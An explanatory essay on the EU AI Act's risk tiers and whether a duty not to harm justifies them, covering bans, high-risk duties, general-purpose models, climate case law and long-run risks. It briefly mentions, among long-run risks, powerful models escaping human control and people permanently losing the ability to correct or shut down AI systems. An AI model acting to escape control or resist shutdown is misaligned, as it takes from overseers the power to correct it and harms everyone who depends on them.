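# Risk-tiered AI regulation: whether a duty not to harm justifies it, and whether it is adequate for long-run risks

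## What risk-tiered AI law requires, and what a duty not to harm is

Risk-tiered regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) sorts AI systems or models by the risk they pose and attaches heavier duties to the higher tiers. The main example is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Council of the EU's overview, *Artificial intelligence act*, presents it as the first law on AI anywhere. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which added two bans, eased several duties and postponed the duties on high-risk systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the new wording in a marked-up text of the Act.

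Two disputes about laws of this type are easy to confuse. The first is over what entitles a legislature to impose them. One answer is that they only hold companies to a duty everyone already has, the duty not to harm others. The second is over whether they protect people against the worst that advanced AI might do in the long run, or come too late and cover too little.

### How the Act sorts AI

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which makes a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death equal to a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths, at 0.001 expected deaths each. But the Act does not prescribe multiplication. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no method of calculation anywhere from the Commission's original impact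 assessment to its recent guidelines. They read the Act as putting severity first, which would presumably rank the rarer but larger disaster higher. The choice between multiplying and putting severity first matters a good deal for catastrophes whose probability nobody can measure.

The Act does not define harm. The term is not among the seventy numbered definitions in Article 3, as amended, though Article 1 names what the law protects: health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The nearest substitute is the definition of a "serious incident", which covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A violation of someone's rights can therefore count as a serious incident even if the person suffers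 no injury and loses no money.

A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. "Placing on the market" means first making a system or model available in the EU, and most of a provider's duties depend on that event.

The top tier consists of the practices prohibited by Article 5, such as social scoring. A city authority breaks the law if it rates residents on their social behaviour and then denies them a school place over something unrelated. The company that sold it the software also breaks the law, because the ban covers supply as well as use. The bans differ in how much they depend on harm. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only where the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, while the ban on scraping faces from the internet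 to build recognition databases has no such condition. Some bans have exceptions for a good purpose. An employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, but an airline may monitor a pilot's tiredness, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. The two bans added in 2026 apply from 2 December 2026 and cover AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

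The Act allows a high-risk system, such as software that filters job applications, on the EU market only if it meets set requirements. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is that it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself the product, and EU law already requires an outside check of that product. The second is that it falls under Annex III, which lists uses in areas such as recruitment, credit, education, policing and border control. A provider can exempt an Annex III system by showing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, but never if the system profiles people.

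Most of the burden falls on the provider. Under Article 9, it must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, test the system before release, and reduce the residual risk (what remains after safeguards) to an acceptable level. Article 9 gives no figure for "acceptable". The employer that uses the software has lighter duties. As the European Commission summarises them, the employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. None of these high-risk duties applies before December 2027.

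Article 50 adds transparency duties. The provider of a chatbot must design it so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. A deployer that publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI made or altered it. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. They apply in addition to the Act's other duties, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants could fall under both Article 50 and the high-risk rules. That may be why people count the tiers differently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give four categories of risk, while Gasiola and colleagues give three, leaving out transparency because legal scholars have disputed whether it is a distinct level of risk.

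All other systems are minimal risk, the usual example being a spam filter. They are almost entirely outside the Act. The Council of the EU describes them as wholly outside it, but Article 4 applies to every tier. It requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though since the 2026 amendment they only have to try, and don't have to guarantee any level of knowledge.

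The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Its tiers depend on a system's intended purpose, and the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Act* recounts that the drafters noticed a system such as ChatGPT has no single purpose. They therefore put duties on the provider of the underlying model. That provider must document how it trained and tested the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to models of that capability. The Act presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train belongs in this group. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises compliance with the rules for general-purpose models.

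### Negative and positive duties

Suppose a village draws its water from one well. Each villager has a duty not to poison it, which is a negative duty, a duty to refrain from doing something to others. Now suppose a stranger has poisoned the well and left. Any duty the villagers have to clean it is a positive duty, a duty to do something for others. To harm someone, in the ordinary sense, is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The poisoner harms the people who drink. A villager who could have cleaned the well but stayed at home has allowed harm to happen, which most people judge less severely than causing it.

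A negative duty, such as the duty not to harm, can require action. Someone who stores barrels of poison uphill from a well has to check them for leaks, and if they leak because nobody checked, doing nothing is hardly a defense. Much of what the AI Act requires of providers, such as testing, monitoring and correcting faults, looks like a set of positive duties to help others. Whether it is depends on whether the provider is rescuing people from a danger someone else created or preventing its own systems from harming them.

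Many philosophers hold that there is a constraint against doing harm: the reason not to do harm is stronger than the reason to prevent an equal harm. If they are right, a villager may not poison one family's well even if doing so would keep two other families' wells clean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, if there is no such difference, there would be no objection to bombing civilians whenever this reduced the total number of deaths in a war, and there ought to be an outcry at the failure to save millions of children from malnutrition and disease. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, accept that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, while almost all of their opponents reject this. For a consequentialist, whether AI law enforces a negative duty matters much less than whether it prevents more harm than it causes.

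Even those who accept the constraint disagree about where doing ends and allowing begins. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, surveys the main attempts to draw the line. Philippa Foot drew it by whether the agent starts or sustains the sequence of events that leads to the harm, and Warren Quinn by whether the harm comes from the agent's action or inaction. Shelly Kagan and Jonathan Bennett proposed tests that compare what happened with what would have happened had the agent behaved otherwise. Jeff McMahan worked on a harder case, in which someone removes a barrier that was holding back a harm, and it matters whether the same person put the barrier up. Similarly, if an AI company switches off a safeguard it built and a user then does damage, it is unclear whether the company has done the damage or only allowed it.

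A reason to help is also weaker than a duty to help. In the 3:16 AM interview *On doing and allowing harm*, Woollard says she has a moral reason to run a marathon for a life-saving charity, but nobody can require her to justify not running. She does have a duty not to poison the village well, so the other villagers can demand that she not do it and blame her if she does.

### What it means to justify a law by a duty

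Laws coerce people, so they need a justification. To justify a law by a duty is to claim that the law enforces something people already owe each other. A ban on poisoning wells, for example, forbids only what villagers already had a duty not to do, and adds a penalty and someone to impose it. The duty must exist independently of the law, and others must be entitled to demand that people fulfill it, so the marathon example could not justify a statute.

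The bans of 2026 come close to the pattern. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes intimate images made without consent as sexual violence and abuse against individuals in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, and adds that the same conduct may also break criminal law. This conduct was plainly wrong before the AI rule existed. By contrast, nobody had a duty to register a high-risk system in an EU database before the Act, so if a negative duty justifies this rule, it does so indirectly, through an argument that registration is needed to stop people from being harmed.

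Whether a duty is negative or positive also depends on whose duty it is. When the village council forbids poisoning, it holds the villagers to a negative duty, but it does so out of a positive duty to protect them from each other. In the same way, a state can fulfil a positive duty by imposing a negative one on companies. People who say that the AI Act is about protection and people who say that it is about not harming may therefore be describing the same article. The Act also imposes negative duties on the state itself, since it counts public authorities among providers and deployers. Article 5, for example, bars the police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public, apart from listed exceptions such as the search for abduction victims.

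### Three kinds of long-run risk

A long-run risk is a risk of severe, lasting harm from advanced AI, which may affect future people as well as present ones. For example, the European Commission says, under the heading of systemic risk, that powerful models could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or large cyberattacks, escape human control, or distort human behaviour and beliefs on a strategic scale. Three outcomes need to be considered separately because a duty not to harm applies differently to each.

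- **Mass death of people now alive.** A model might guide a small group through making and releasing a pathogen. The victims exist already, and each has the same claim not to be killed as the villager at the well. What is uncertain is the probability, and how much of the blame belongs to the company when someone else releases the pathogen.
- **Lasting loss of human control.** People might become permanently unable to correct or shut down the systems that run their economies and governments. Nobody need die. The harm would lie in losing the power to decide, and it would fall on people now living and on everyone born afterwards into the same condition.
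- **The loss of future generations who are never born.** If humanity died out, all the people who would otherwise have lived would never exist. It is hard to say that they are worse off, because there is no "they". The Commission's list does not mention this loss.

One event can involve more than one of these. Extinction would kill about eight billion people and also prevent every later generation. Someone who recognises duties only to people who exist at some time can condemn the killing but not the prevention of later generations. This difference matters when the probability of extinction is small. If only the living count, the harm is at most about eight billion deaths, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction equals 8,000 expected deaths, which is bad but comparable with other things that governments regulate. Counting possible future people as well removes that limit, and even a tiny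 chance of extinction could then outweigh almost anything else.

### Why a justified law may still fail to protect

Even if the AI Act does enforce a duty not to harm, it might not protect anyone from a long-run risk. The village rule against poisoning is fully justified, but it is useless if the poison comes down a river from the next valley, or if the fine arrives after everyone has drunk. Similarly, the ban on social scoring could be entirely right and have no bearing on an engineered pandemic. We can check whether each rule is justified on its own, but whether the law is adequate depends on all its rules together and on which rules are missing.

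Conversely, a law that forbade all further training of large models might protect people very well yet demand more of companies than any duty they owe requires. The two questions are also in some tension, because basing AI law only on negative duties to identifiable people limits how far it may go against long-run risks, unless those duties turn out to cover small chances of harm and people who do not yet exist.

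## The view that the tiers enforce duties not to harm

The most direct defence of risk-tiered AI law is that it demands little that people did not already owe each other. The AI Act, on this view, works out what the duty not to harm means for those who make and use AI systems, and backs it with fines. The argument runs like this:

1. People owe each other a negative duty not to harm one another, which includes a duty not to expose others to unjustified risks of harm.
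2. A state may enforce this duty in advance, before anyone suffers, when the harm would be grave or when no later payment could make up for it.
3. Some uses of AI, and some AI models, expose people to risks of that sort.
4. The Act's tiers roughly track how strict the duty is in each class of case.
5. So the tiers enforce a duty that people already owe.

The argument depends mostly on the second half of premise 1. Without it, a state could punish a company whose product had hurt somebody, but could not act against the many companies whose products carry a risk and happen to hurt nobody. Nearly everything in the Act applies before any harm has occurred. Philosophers disagree about whether a risk that never results in harm wrongs the person exposed to it. If it does not, the argument no longer supports most of the Act. The word "unjustified" also matters, because driving to work puts pedestrians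 at some small risk and hardly anyone thinks it violates a duty.

Premise 2 is easier to defend. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed an offence in most countries, and few people find this unjust. The clause about compensation is particularly relevant to AI, because victims often cannot find out what happened to them. If a hiring tool wrongly screens someone out, she sees only a rejection email, and she can hardly sue over a defect she has no reason to suspect. Premise 3 is true if there are even a few clear cases. Premise 4 is about this particular law, so testing it requires going through the tiers.

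### Bans as near-absolute constraints

The bans in Article 5 have the form of a moral constraint in that they rule out certain conduct even when it would do some good. A provider can make a high-risk system lawful by adding safeguards, but it cannot make a social scoring system lawful by testing it more or by showing that the benefits exceed the harms.

The ban on manipulation fits this view best. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, it applies to a system that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A betting app would meet these conditions if it detected when a user was about to stop and flashed messages too brief for him to notice, leading him to stake his rent money. The ban's comparison with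 what the person would otherwise have decided closely resembles the ordinary idea of harm as making someone worse off. The ban is narrower than the moral duty, since using the same trick to sell a slightly worse toothpaste would probably not cause significant harm. This doesn't undermine the argument, because a state can enforce only part of a duty.

Social scoring fits this view less neatly. The Act bans scoring people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to what they did. Suppose a school has one place left and refuses it to a girl because her father has unpaid parking fines. Another child takes the place, so the total harm may be no greater than if the school had drawn lots. The refusal seems wrong because of the reason for it. The rule still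 enforces a negative duty, but it looks more like a duty not to treat people unfairly than a duty not to harm them. The test of "unjustified" treatment is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a constraint, because someone has to weigh the justification to know whether the ban applies.

#### The 2026 ban on sexual imagery

The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) counts ten bans in Article 5, up from eight before the two additions in 2026. The ban on intimate images covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Its main targets are "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude.

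The recitals to the European Union's amending regulation set out the limits of the bans. "Realistic" refers to how the system depicts the person, so the ban covers a lifelike fake in an absurd setting but not a cartoon. It allows changing the background of an existing intimate picture, because this exposes nothing further. Doctors may use AI to produce intimate depictions of a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency, if they need them for diagnosis or treatment. The ban on child sexual abuse material allows for police investigations and for tests of whether a system can produce such material.

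The ban's requirements depend on a person's role. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental output does not count. A provider breaks it by placing on the market a system intended for that purpose. A provider also breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from its system without significant technical modification, and the provider has not built in reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals suggest removing such material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of abuse. These measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

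Much of this supports the negative-duty reading. Consent lifts the ban on intimate images, as one would expect if the duty is owed to the person pictured, who can waive it. The ban on child sexual abuse material has no consent clause, presumably because a child cannot waive the duty. But the provider of a general image generator has to take only reasonable care, which is far from an absolute constraint and is the standard one would expect in the high-risk tier. ComplexDiscovery (2026), a publication for legal and cybersecurity professionals, accordingly describes the ban as "conditional". The strictness of the duty therefore varies within a tier as well as between tiers. This is compatible with Premise 4, because the premise requires only a rough match and the maker of a general tool is further from the harm than the person who uses it to humiliate somebody.

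It is harder to explain why the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. A man who makes a fake nude of his neighbour at home therefore seems to fall outside the ban on use, although he is the one who most plainly wrongs her. Criminal law may still apply to him, but the AI Act mainly regulates the people who supply the tool.

According to The Brussels Times (2026), national authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

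#### Exceptions and the limits of the bans

Several of the bans have exceptions for cases where the stakes are high enough. Gasiola and colleagues take these exceptions as a sign that the legislature was balancing harms against legitimate purposes. They argue that an employer's emotion-recognition system is just as intrusive when its purpose is medical, but that the purpose justifies the intrusion. A defender of the negative-duty view can reply that few people who believe in constraints think they are absolute. Most accept a threshold, and think one may harm an innocent person to avert a disaster but not to produce a modest benefit.

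The rules on live facial recognition in public places look much like a threshold. The police normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, and they must consider how serious, probable and widespread the harm would be if they did not use the system. The exceptions for abduction victims and imminent threats to life fit that description well. A third exception lets the police look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. It fits less well, because the crime has already happened and finding the suspect might not prevent another.

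The ban on inferring emotions also depends on where people are. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines apply this ban to recruitment but not to commerce. A customer-service chatbot may infer a caller's mood from her voice, and a billboard may choose an advertisement to suit a passer-by's apparent feelings. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* calls the guidelines non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice, but the ban itself mentions only workplaces and education. If reading someone's emotions without permission is wrong in itself, it's hard to see why it would be acceptable in a shop. The better explanation is that an employee cannot easily walk away and could lose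 her job because of a mistaken guess about her mood. In that case the ban guards against a risk of harm, and it also prohibits some uses that would never have caused that harm.

The bans also have a geographical limit. EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits at home. A duty not to harm others is owed equally to people inside and outside the EU. A European company that sells a social scoring system abroad may therefore breach the moral duty while complying with Article 5. This limit counts against describing the bans as near-absolute, though it does not undermine the case for them inside the EU.

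### High-risk requirements as a duty of care

A motorist may expose pedestrians to some risk if she keeps her brakes in order and watches the road. Lawyers call this obligation a duty of care, and someone who breaches it and injures another person is liable for negligence. The Act similarly allows providers of high-risk systems to expose people to risk if they first reduce it to an acceptable level.

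Article 9 requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The provider must estimate those risks and the risks from foreseeable misuse, and add any that come to light once the system is on the market. It must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

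Suppose a tool that screens 10,000 job applicants a year would wrongly reject 300 of them. Better training data reduces this to 120, and having a recruiter review borderline cases reduces it further to 40. Those 40 expected rejections are the residual risk. Article 9 permits the provider to sell the tool if the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable.

#### "As far as possible" or as far as reasonable

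The Commission's original 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argued that this standard was unworkable because a provider can always take one more measure, and the standard does not let it consider the cost of doing so.

Their main evidence comes from medical devices, where EU law already used the phrase "as far as possible". The device rules define this as reducing risk as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, but the AI proposal left that definition out. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the phrase as roughly equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable", a test that lets manufacturers weigh costs. The standard-setters then clarified that manufacturers in Europe could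 not take economic considerations into account. An industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about where to stop reducing risk. The strict rule also encouraged companies to hide their reasoning, as some consultants advised manufacturers to continue their cost-benefit analyses but keep them in a separate document.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which required that residual risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". They explained reasonableness using the law of negligence, under which courts in common-law countries consider four things: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution makes the activity less useful. Their example of the last is that a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would reduce accidents but leave cars of little use. They also point out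 that reasonableness can be a stricter test than feasibility, because a system with every feasible safeguard might still be too dangerous for the benefit it brings, and a reasonable provider would then not release it.

In the hiring example, suppose rebuilding the model on newly collected data would cost €20 million and prevent five more wrongful rejections a year, while a €20,000 change to how the model treats career breaks would prevent ten. A reasonable provider would make the change and probably not rebuild the model. A strict reading of "as far as possible" would require the provider to do both.

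The final Act combines the two approaches. Providers must reduce risks by design "as far as technically feasible", with no mention of cost and without the Parliament's phrase "reasonably judged". But the measures need only be "appropriate and targeted", and Article 9 concerns only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design or information. A company could fairly read the Act as allowing it to weigh costs, and an authority could fairly answer that cost is irrelevant as long as the technology exists. I expect the courts will end up deciding this.

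The choice of standard matters for the negative-duty view. Premise 1 forbids only unjustified risks, so reasonableness is the natural standard. But judging reasonableness means counting benefits to everyone, including the employer who saves time and the applicants the tool ranks highly, whereas a constraint against doing harm is meant to stop people from harming some to benefit others. The more freely a provider may trade one group's risk against another group's benefit, the less Article 9 looks like the enforcement of a constraint. The usual answer is that everyone gains from a rule that lets each person impose modest risks, as with driving. This is less convincing in the case of an applicant who bears the risk of a hiring tool and gets nothing from it.

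Two features of Article 9 fit a duty of care badly on any reading. First, it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce, so the assessment seems to leave out a grave risk that no design or warning could reduce, even though a careful person would not release a product with such a risk. Second, the provider makes the first judgment of its own risks. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose measurement methods that put their systems in a lower tier.

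### General-purpose models and the duty to warn

Most of the harm a general-purpose model could do would come through other companies' products or through its users. The duties that apply to these models therefore resemble a chemical supplier's duty not to sell a corrosive liquid without a warning and a secure cap. If the supplier sells the liquid in an unmarked bottle and a customer is burned, the supplier has wronged the customer, even though the customer opened the bottle.

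Article 53 supplies the warning by requiring the provider to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. For models with systemic risk, the duty to assess and mitigate that risk corresponds to the secure cap. A provider whose model exceeds the computing threshold can argue that it nonetheless poses no systemic risk, as one would expect if the duty depends on the danger.

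Article 25 applies a similar idea to finished systems. If a company turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, it takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider must tell it about known limitations and failures. But the original provider can avoid this duty to share information just by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

Other requirements fit a duty not to harm less well. Providers need not supply the documentation if they publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its architecture and information on its use under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses systemic risk. Publishing those details partly serves as a warning, but a supplier who gave corrosive liquid away would still have to label it. The required copyright policy protects authors and publishers against infringement,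 which is also a negative duty, but one unrelated to how dangerous the model is.

### A CV-screening tool, from harm to fine

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that ranks job applicants. The company trained it on ten years of one hospital's hiring decisions, in which people with career breaks rarely got an interview, so the tool learned to rank such people lower. When a well-qualified nurse who spent three years caring for her children applies, the tool ranks her near the bottom, and she never hears why.

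The tool is high-risk under Annex III, and the company probably cannot claim an exemption, because ranking people by their personal histories is a form of profiling. The main requirements for high-risk systems would apply to the nurse's case as follows.

| Requirement | Effect on the nurse's case | Forbids or commands |
|---|---|---|
| Do not infer applicants' emotions, or their race or religion from their faces (Article 5) | Keeps these guesses out of her ranking | Forbids |
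| Do not sell the tool until it meets the requirements (Article 16) | Keeps an unchecked tool away from her application | Forbids |
| Identify and reduce risks (Article 9) | Should reveal the penalty for career breaks | Commands |
| Examine the training data for bias and correct it (Article 10) | Addresses the source of the penalty | Commands |
| Keep documentation and build in automatic logs (Articles 11 and 12) | Helps an authority find out why she ranked low | Commands |
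| State accuracy and known limitations in the instructions (Article 13) | Warns the hospital not to rely on the ranking alone | Commands |
| Design the tool for human oversight (Article 14) | Lets a recruiter overrule the ranking | Commands |
| Control feedback loops (Article 15) | Stops the tool from learning from its own rejections | Commands |
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a faulty tool (Article 20) | Protects later applicants | Commands |
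| Affix the EU's CE conformity mark and register the tool (Articles 48 and 49) | Little direct effect | Commands |

The hospital has duties of its own under Article 26. It must assign someone to oversee the tool, monitor how the tool works, and suspend it if the hospital has reason to think it poses a risk of the kind the Act defines.

If the company ignores the high-risk requirements, Article 99 allows a fine of up to €15 million or, for a large company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. If it adds a feature that infers applicants' emotions from video interviews, it engages in a prohibited practice and the higher maximum fine applies. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum would be €30 million in the first case and €70 million in the second, a difference in the direction premise 4 predicts.

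On the negative-duty view, the 16-month postponement of these requirements delayed enforcement of the company's duty but did not change the duty itself. The nurse has the same complaint against the company before the deadline as after it. In its recitals, the European Union explains the delay partly by technical standards arriving late. That is a reason to hold back fines, but it does not permit anyone to impose careless risks in the meantime.

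### Conditions and commands

Eight of the ten rows in the table command something, so a critic can object that the Act consists mostly of positive duties.

Defenders of this view can reply that these commands are conditions on being allowed to impose a risk. The law requires motorists to have working brakes, but someone who never drives can ignore the rule, so it amounts to a prohibition on driving without working brakes. Likewise, a company that sells no hiring tool has no duty to test one. A duty to rescue a child from a pond is different, because a passer-by has it even if he has done nothing that puts anyone at risk.

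To enforce a duty not to harm, a condition on a risky activity must also make the risk smaller or easier to justify. If a state required every motorist to donate to an orchestra, people could avoid paying by not driving, but the donation would not enforce a duty not to harm pedestrians. Bias checks, human oversight and the duty to recall a faulty tool all meet this requirement. The documentation and logs listed in the table meet it less directly, by helping the provider and the authorities find faults that they can then correct.

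Registration is harder to justify as a way of enforcing a duty not to harm. A number plate doesn't make a car safer, but it helps the police find a driver who has hit someone, and a database of high-risk systems could serve the same purpose. This helps explain an odd rule in Article 49. A provider that concludes that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, and so is not high-risk, must still register it. Providers are tempted to choose too low a tier, and a register of these decisions gives authorities something to check. But almost any reporting duty helps enforcement a little. That help justifies a duty only in proportion to its size, so someone would have to show that authorities use the register.

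Other duties more clearly fail to fit this view. The duty in Article 4 to support staff's understanding of AI covers even a company that uses only a spam filter, which poses almost no risk. The public summary of a general-purpose model's training content mostly helps people find out whether a company used their work, and does little to prevent dangerous uses. Article 16 requires providers to make high-risk systems accessible to people with disabilities. A blind recruiter who cannot operate the CV tool is no worse off than before it existed, unless her employer requires her to use it. If her employer doesn't, the duty to make the tool usable for her is a duty to include her in a benefit, and it needs a justification such as equality.

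## The view that the justification lies elsewhere: protection, balancing or liability

If a duty such as making a hiring tool usable for a blind recruiter needs a justification other than the duty not to harm, perhaps the whole Act does too. One rival view is that a state owes people protection from each other, whether or not companies have wronged anyone. Another is that a rule is justified when its benefits exceed its costs. Defenders of liability would drop most of the Act and instead make companies pay for any harm they cause.

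### The state's duty to protect

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 states, including every EU member. It mostly prohibits states from doing certain things, such as torturing people. But the European Court of Human Rights also reads positive obligations into it, so a state can violate the right to life by failing to protect people from a danger it knew about.

In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby shacks and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life, and that states must regulate dangerous activities, public or private, with rules on licensing, operation, safety and supervision. The AI Act's high-risk tier has much the same structure, with requirements before a system reaches the market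 and monitoring afterwards.

This view can explain parts of the Act that a duty not to harm explains poorly, such as registration, because a state that has to supervise high-risk systems needs to know where they are. It is harder to say how much protection a state owes, and courts leave legislatures a lot of room to decide. Two climate cases show how much room they leave and how courts treat burdens that fall later.

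#### The German climate order

Germany's climate statute of 2019 required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from their 1990 level by 2030. It left later cuts to a plan the government would draw up in 2025. The complainants included children in Germany and residents of Bangladesh and Nepal, who argued mainly that the state was failing to protect them.

The complainants lost on that argument. In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the state must protect life and health against climate change, whoever causes it, and that this can include a duty to protect future generations, but it found no breach. The court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), gives two examples of policies that would have failed, neither of which describes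 the statute: one that did not aim at climate neutrality at all, and one that relied only on adapting to a warmer climate.

The complainants won on a different ground. The constitution obliges Germany to reach climate neutrality eventually, and the emissions allowed before 2030 would use up much of what the country could still emit. Suppose a country can emit ten more units in total and its law allows eight by 2030. Only two are then left for everyone living after 2030. Since nearly everything people do still causes emissions, the state would have to restrict nearly everything. The judges held that fundamental rights protect freedom over time, and that the legislature could not push so much of the burden onto later years without preparing for it. They gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set rules for the period after 2030. Krämer-Hoppe (2021), in *The Climate Protection Order of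 the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany*, calls this protection of freedom over time a new dimension of human rights.

The order therefore supports the protection view less than it may seem to. The judges objected to restrictions that the state would later have to impose, which is closer to a breach of a negative duty than to a failure to protect. Their reasoning also depends on a fixed total of emissions, since each tonne emitted now leaves one less for later. AI has no such total, so the claim that releasing dangerous models now will force harsh controls on everyone later is a prediction, whereas the German court could calculate how much of the total would remain.

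Two of the Federal Constitutional Court's other holdings would be more useful in an argument about AI. The first is that, where the science is uncertain, the legislature must still take account of sufficiently reliable signs of serious or irreversible damage. The second is that Germany can't excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions. Both rest on a constitutional article about the natural foundations of life, so they wouldn't automatically extend to AI.

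#### KlimaSeniorinnen

The Strasbourg court went further in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, decided in April 2024. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that their government was exposing them to dangerous heatwaves by doing too little about climate change. By sixteen votes to one, the court held that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, which it read to include protection from the serious effects of climate change on life and health. Switzerland had missed its own 2020 emissions target and had not set a carbon budget or any equivalent national limit.

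This was a breach of a positive obligation. The court gave states little discretion over whether to aim for climate neutrality, but wide discretion over how to reach it. It noted that later generations would bear a growing burden, but treated the Convention's legal duties as owed by states to people now alive.

The Swiss case rested on decades of climate science and on targets that governments had already accepted. Nothing comparable exists for loss of control over AI. A court might well find a breach if a state had no rules on a danger its own experts had documented, but it would be much less likely to decide where the threshold for systemic risk should be. So the duty to protect is a good reason to have a law like the AI Act, but it doesn't help much in deciding how strict each tier should be. The postponement of the high-risk duties, for example, would probably not breach the duty to protect,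 because data protection and discrimination law already apply to hiring tools.

### Weighing benefits against costs

A supporter of balancing would adopt a testing rule that costs companies €50 million a year if it prevents harm worth €80 million, but not if it prevents only €30 million of harm, even if each harm wrongs somebody.

The EU's treaties partly support this view. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods and services can cross borders freely. This explains why the EU could legislate in place of 27 governments, but not why anyone should ban social scoring, since a uniform rule permitting it would have removed trade barriers just as well.

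The treaties also require proportionality, meaning that EU action may not go beyond what is needed to achieve its aims. The EU's Court of Justice asks whether a measure is suitable, whether a less burdensome one would do, and whether its disadvantages are out of proportion to its aims. Only the last question resembles weighing costs against benefits. Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023) note in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* that the court usually intervenes only when a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

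#### Ebers's criticisms

Ebers (2024) argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that regulating by risk is right but that the Act often fails to do it. He is a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, and the paper discloses support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association.

One of Ebers's complaints is that the AI Act counts harms and leaves out benefits. People take risks to gain something, so a legislature cannot judge which risks are worth taking from a list of possible harms alone. Failing to use AI can also do harm. Suppose an opaque neural network misses 20 of every 1,000 tumours, while a program whose reasoning doctors can follow misses 50. The EU's rules on medical devices let a manufacturer argue that the network's benefit outweighs its opacity. Ebers found it unclear whether the AI Act, which can apply to the same device, allows that argument.

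The complaint is somewhat overstated. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider benefits when it adds uses to the high-risk list, as Ebers acknowledges, and the wording of Article 9 arguably leaves a provider some room to consider them too. He wants a separate test of whether the benefits outweigh the risks, instead of treating benefits as one factor among many.

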